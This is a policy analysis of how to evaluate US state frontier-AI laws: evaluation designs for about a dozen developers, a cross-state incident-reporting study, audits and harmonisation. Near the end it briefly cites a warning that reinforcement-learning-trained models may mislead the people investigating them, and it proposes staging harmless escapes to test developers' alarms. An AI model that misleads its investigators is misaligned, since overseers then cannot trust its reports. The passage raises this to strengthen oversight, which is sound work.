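The Carnegie report reflects unusually good knowledge of the law, partly because some of its writers helped shape the law's intellectual basis. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another Carnegie author, co-led the California report. Both also signed the 2025 article with Bommasani. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the Carnegie project has joined OpenAI. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weak confirmation, and California should have someone else evaluate SB 53.

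### Designs for about a dozen firms

Policy researchers have several methods for finding out whether a rule is effective. The table shows how well each method works when the rule covers about a dozen developers.

| Design | What officials do | With about 12 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes fixed in advance | Publish what they will measure, and what would count as failure, before the rule starts | Feasible |
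| Common definitions | Agree with other jurisdictions on what an incident is and when the deadline starts to run | Feasible but slow |
| Staggered start | Apply a duty to some developers earlier than to others | Feasible for inspections, poor for whole laws |
| Comparison around a threshold | Compare developers just above the line with those just below | Not feasible |
| Pilot | Try the rule with a few volunteers | Feasible for finding faults in a form, poor for measuring effects |
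| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who comes under the rule | Detects only very large effects among developers; useful where there are many cases |

Choosing outcome measures in advance takes almost no effort and prevents an agency from searching its records afterwards for a number that improved. The agency should also decide in advance what result would count as failure. For example, if it decides that a reporting rule has failed unless developers repair faults at least five days sooner, it will be harder to claim success based on the number of forms received.

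Definitions take longer to settle than legislators expect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents covered. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that disclosures about AI incidents will be unreliable because there is no standard for reporting them either. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. If one company starts counting when an engineer sees an alarm and another when its lawyers confirm the cause, their reporting times aren't comparable.

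A staggered start works best where an agency lacks the staff to do everything at once. If it can inspect only four of 12 developers every six months, it can choose the order at random and compare the developers it has inspected with those still waiting. A random order is also fairer than letting officials choose. But the waiting developers may start preparing early, which would make the inspections look less effective than they are.

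Under California's law, developers that reach only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report, while those that also have more than $500 million in revenue must publish a full safety framework. Comparing developers just above and just below the revenue threshold could help show what effect the framework requirement has, but an analyst would need dozens of developers with revenue of roughly $400 million to $600 million, and there may be none. Counting models instead of developers does not help much, since the same staff build all of a company's models under the same policies.

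Randomisation among developers is possible in principle. There are 924 ways to choose which six of 12 developers fall under the rule. If the rule had no effect, all six would repair their faults faster than every developer outside it, or all six slower, in two of the 924 draws, or 0.2 percent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a limit of 0.5 percent for new causal claims, so a split that clean would pass. If one developer outside the rule was faster than two of those under it, and the split was otherwise clean, the trial would fail, because results at least that lopsided would occur in eight draws, or 0.9 percent. Only an almost perfect result could pass, and a legislature might reasonably refuse to exempt half the industry from a safety duty to get it.

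The guidelines cover a different kind of trial, in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without it. They include 33 recommendations, such as keeping the model version fixed and checking whether people in the comparison group use AI anyway. The recommendation most relevant to transfer is that researchers should state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems their finding covers, and what further evidence would be needed to extend it. Policy evaluations rarely include this information, but a state agency could start including it immediately.

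Trials are much more useful when officials randomise something plentiful. Researchers could, for example, send half of the 680 open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard a report with a tested repair attached and the other half a report alone. If 20 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second repaired their worst flaw within 90 days, the difference would just meet the 0.5 percent limit. The trial would measure repair, which is the step that has been failing, but not the effect of restricted access as a whole.

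*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) shows that American federal law already requires agencies to measure performance, and recommends combining pilots, randomised trials and continuing quality checks. It deals mainly with AI systems that organisations buy and use, but the obstacles it identifies, a lack of independence and resources, apply equally to evaluating a reporting rule. In one of its examples, a law school with experts on AI governance almost signed an AI product licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the product.

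### What three states would have to record

Incident reporting is a good candidate for evaluation because two of the three states introducing it have not started yet. The evaluation would test whether a duty to report makes developers notice and repair faults sooner.

Since the three states share the same developers, the best comparison is between kinds of incident. Suppose all three agree to make break-ins at other organisations reportable from the same date, even if nobody is hurt, while attempts that a developer's own defences block still do not have to be reported. The blocked attempts then serve as the comparison group.

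Suppose that before the change, developers took an average of 40 days to repair a weakness that led to a break-in and 38 days to repair one behind a blocked attempt. Two years later, the averages are 22 and 30 days. Repairs after break-ins became 18 days faster, but eight days of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because repairs after blocked attempts became eight days faster without any duty to report them. The estimated effect of the duty is the remaining ten days.

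Each state would have to contribute something different.

| State | What it would record | What this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| California | Every break-in and blocked attempt for at least two years before the change, with the dates of the event, its discovery and the repair | How developers behaved without the duty, and whether the two kinds of incident were already on different trends |
| New York | The first report, a second one after 90 days, and every question officials asked in between | Whether repairs came before or after an official asked about them |
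| Illinois | What auditors find when they search a random sample of the developer's own logs | How many incidents the developer did not report |

Collecting the evidence in the California row is most urgent because, once the definition changes, nobody can observe developers who were not expecting to report. The restaurant study was misleading because its baseline was too short. California can ask developers about past incidents, but developers will have better records of the ones that caused trouble.

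New York's timestamps would help to show whether repairs result from the prospect of reporting or from officials' questions. If most repairs precede any contact with officials, the prospect of reporting is prompting them, and a country with a small agency might get much of the benefit. A country without engineers to ask such questions should expect less benefit if the repairs come after the questions.

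The audits in Illinois matter because the number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that the developer notices and the share of those that it reports. If the developer noticed half of 100 incidents and reported four-fifths of those, it would file 40 reports (100 × 0.5 × 0.8). If the count then fell to 20, there may have been only 50 incidents, or the developer may have noticed only a quarter of 100. Auditors could measure the share noticed by staging harmless escapes in a test environment and counting how many set off an alarm.

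If auditors sampled 50 incidents and estimated that the developer had reported 70 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. That sample would be too small to detect a rise from 70 to 80 percent, but large enough to detect a rise from a third (roughly the share that California alleges OpenAI volunteered) to 70 percent.

All three states would also need the same definitions, one case number for each event so that nobody counts it three times, and permission to share confidential reports with whoever does the analysis. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning can have incentives to mislead the people investigating them, and that researchers have no reliable remedy. When using the logs, investigators should therefore take dates and actions from the computers' own records and check any account a model gives of its behaviour.

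The estimate of ten days could be too low or too high. If a developer installs a better alarm because of the new duty, the alarm will also speed up repairs after blocked attempts, and the comparison will understate the benefit. The lawsuit against OpenAI makes the benefit look larger than it is, because it gives every developer a reason to worry about break-ins specifically. A developer might also record a break-in as a blocked attempt, so the auditors in Illinois should check for this.

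Open-weight models leave a bigger gap, since their developers cannot monitor them. Matias and Zhang want every company in the chain that deploys a model to have reporting duties. Without those duties, the study would apply only to models that developers run themselves.

A two-year baseline and a two-year follow-up would bring results around the end of the decade. On Wiblin's timetable, that is far too late to decide whether to adopt incident reporting. Officials could still use early findings, such as the share of incidents that developers miss, to improve the rule while it operates.

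### Uniform laws leave less to compare

Developers would rather deal with one rule than with fifty state rules, but if every state has the same rule, nobody can find out whether a different one works better. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and welcomed the three states' laws as the start of a national framework. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation critical to reducing the burden on developers, but they also want states to pioneer new policies.

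Federal law could preserve or remove these differences. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan updated in November 2026, would set a federal floor, according to Hashim and colleagues, so states could still pass stricter laws. A federal ceiling would prevent that. In 2025, ARI opposed making SB 53 the uniform national standard. If Congress had done so and barred stricter state laws, Illinois could not have required audits, and the country would have lost its first chance to see what auditors find that developers leave out.

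The sensible approach is for states to use the same definitions and forms but impose different duties. Common definitions would probably save developers much of the expense of complying with different states' laws, since they could keep one set of records. Researchers also need common definitions, because if two states differ in both their definition of an incident and their reporting deadline, either could explain a difference in their results.

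If states set different reporting deadlines, developers will probably file everywhere by the shortest one, so that difference may disappear in practice. But developers cannot remove differences in what officials do. For example, one state might question every company about its reports while another questions a random half, or one might choose the auditors while another lets companies hire their own.

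California's advisers have suggested that the state assign auditors to developers, and Illinois could let developers choose their own. If both states required audits in the same year, each developer's systems would be audited under both methods, so the methods could be compared without a second group of companies. If there were eight developers and the two methods were equally thorough, the chance of the assigned auditor finding more faults at all eight would be only 1 in 256. The states would have to use several audit firms under each method, so that one unusually good firm did not decide the result, and keep the auditors from reading each other's work. The finding would be useful to any country where companies choose and pay their auditors.
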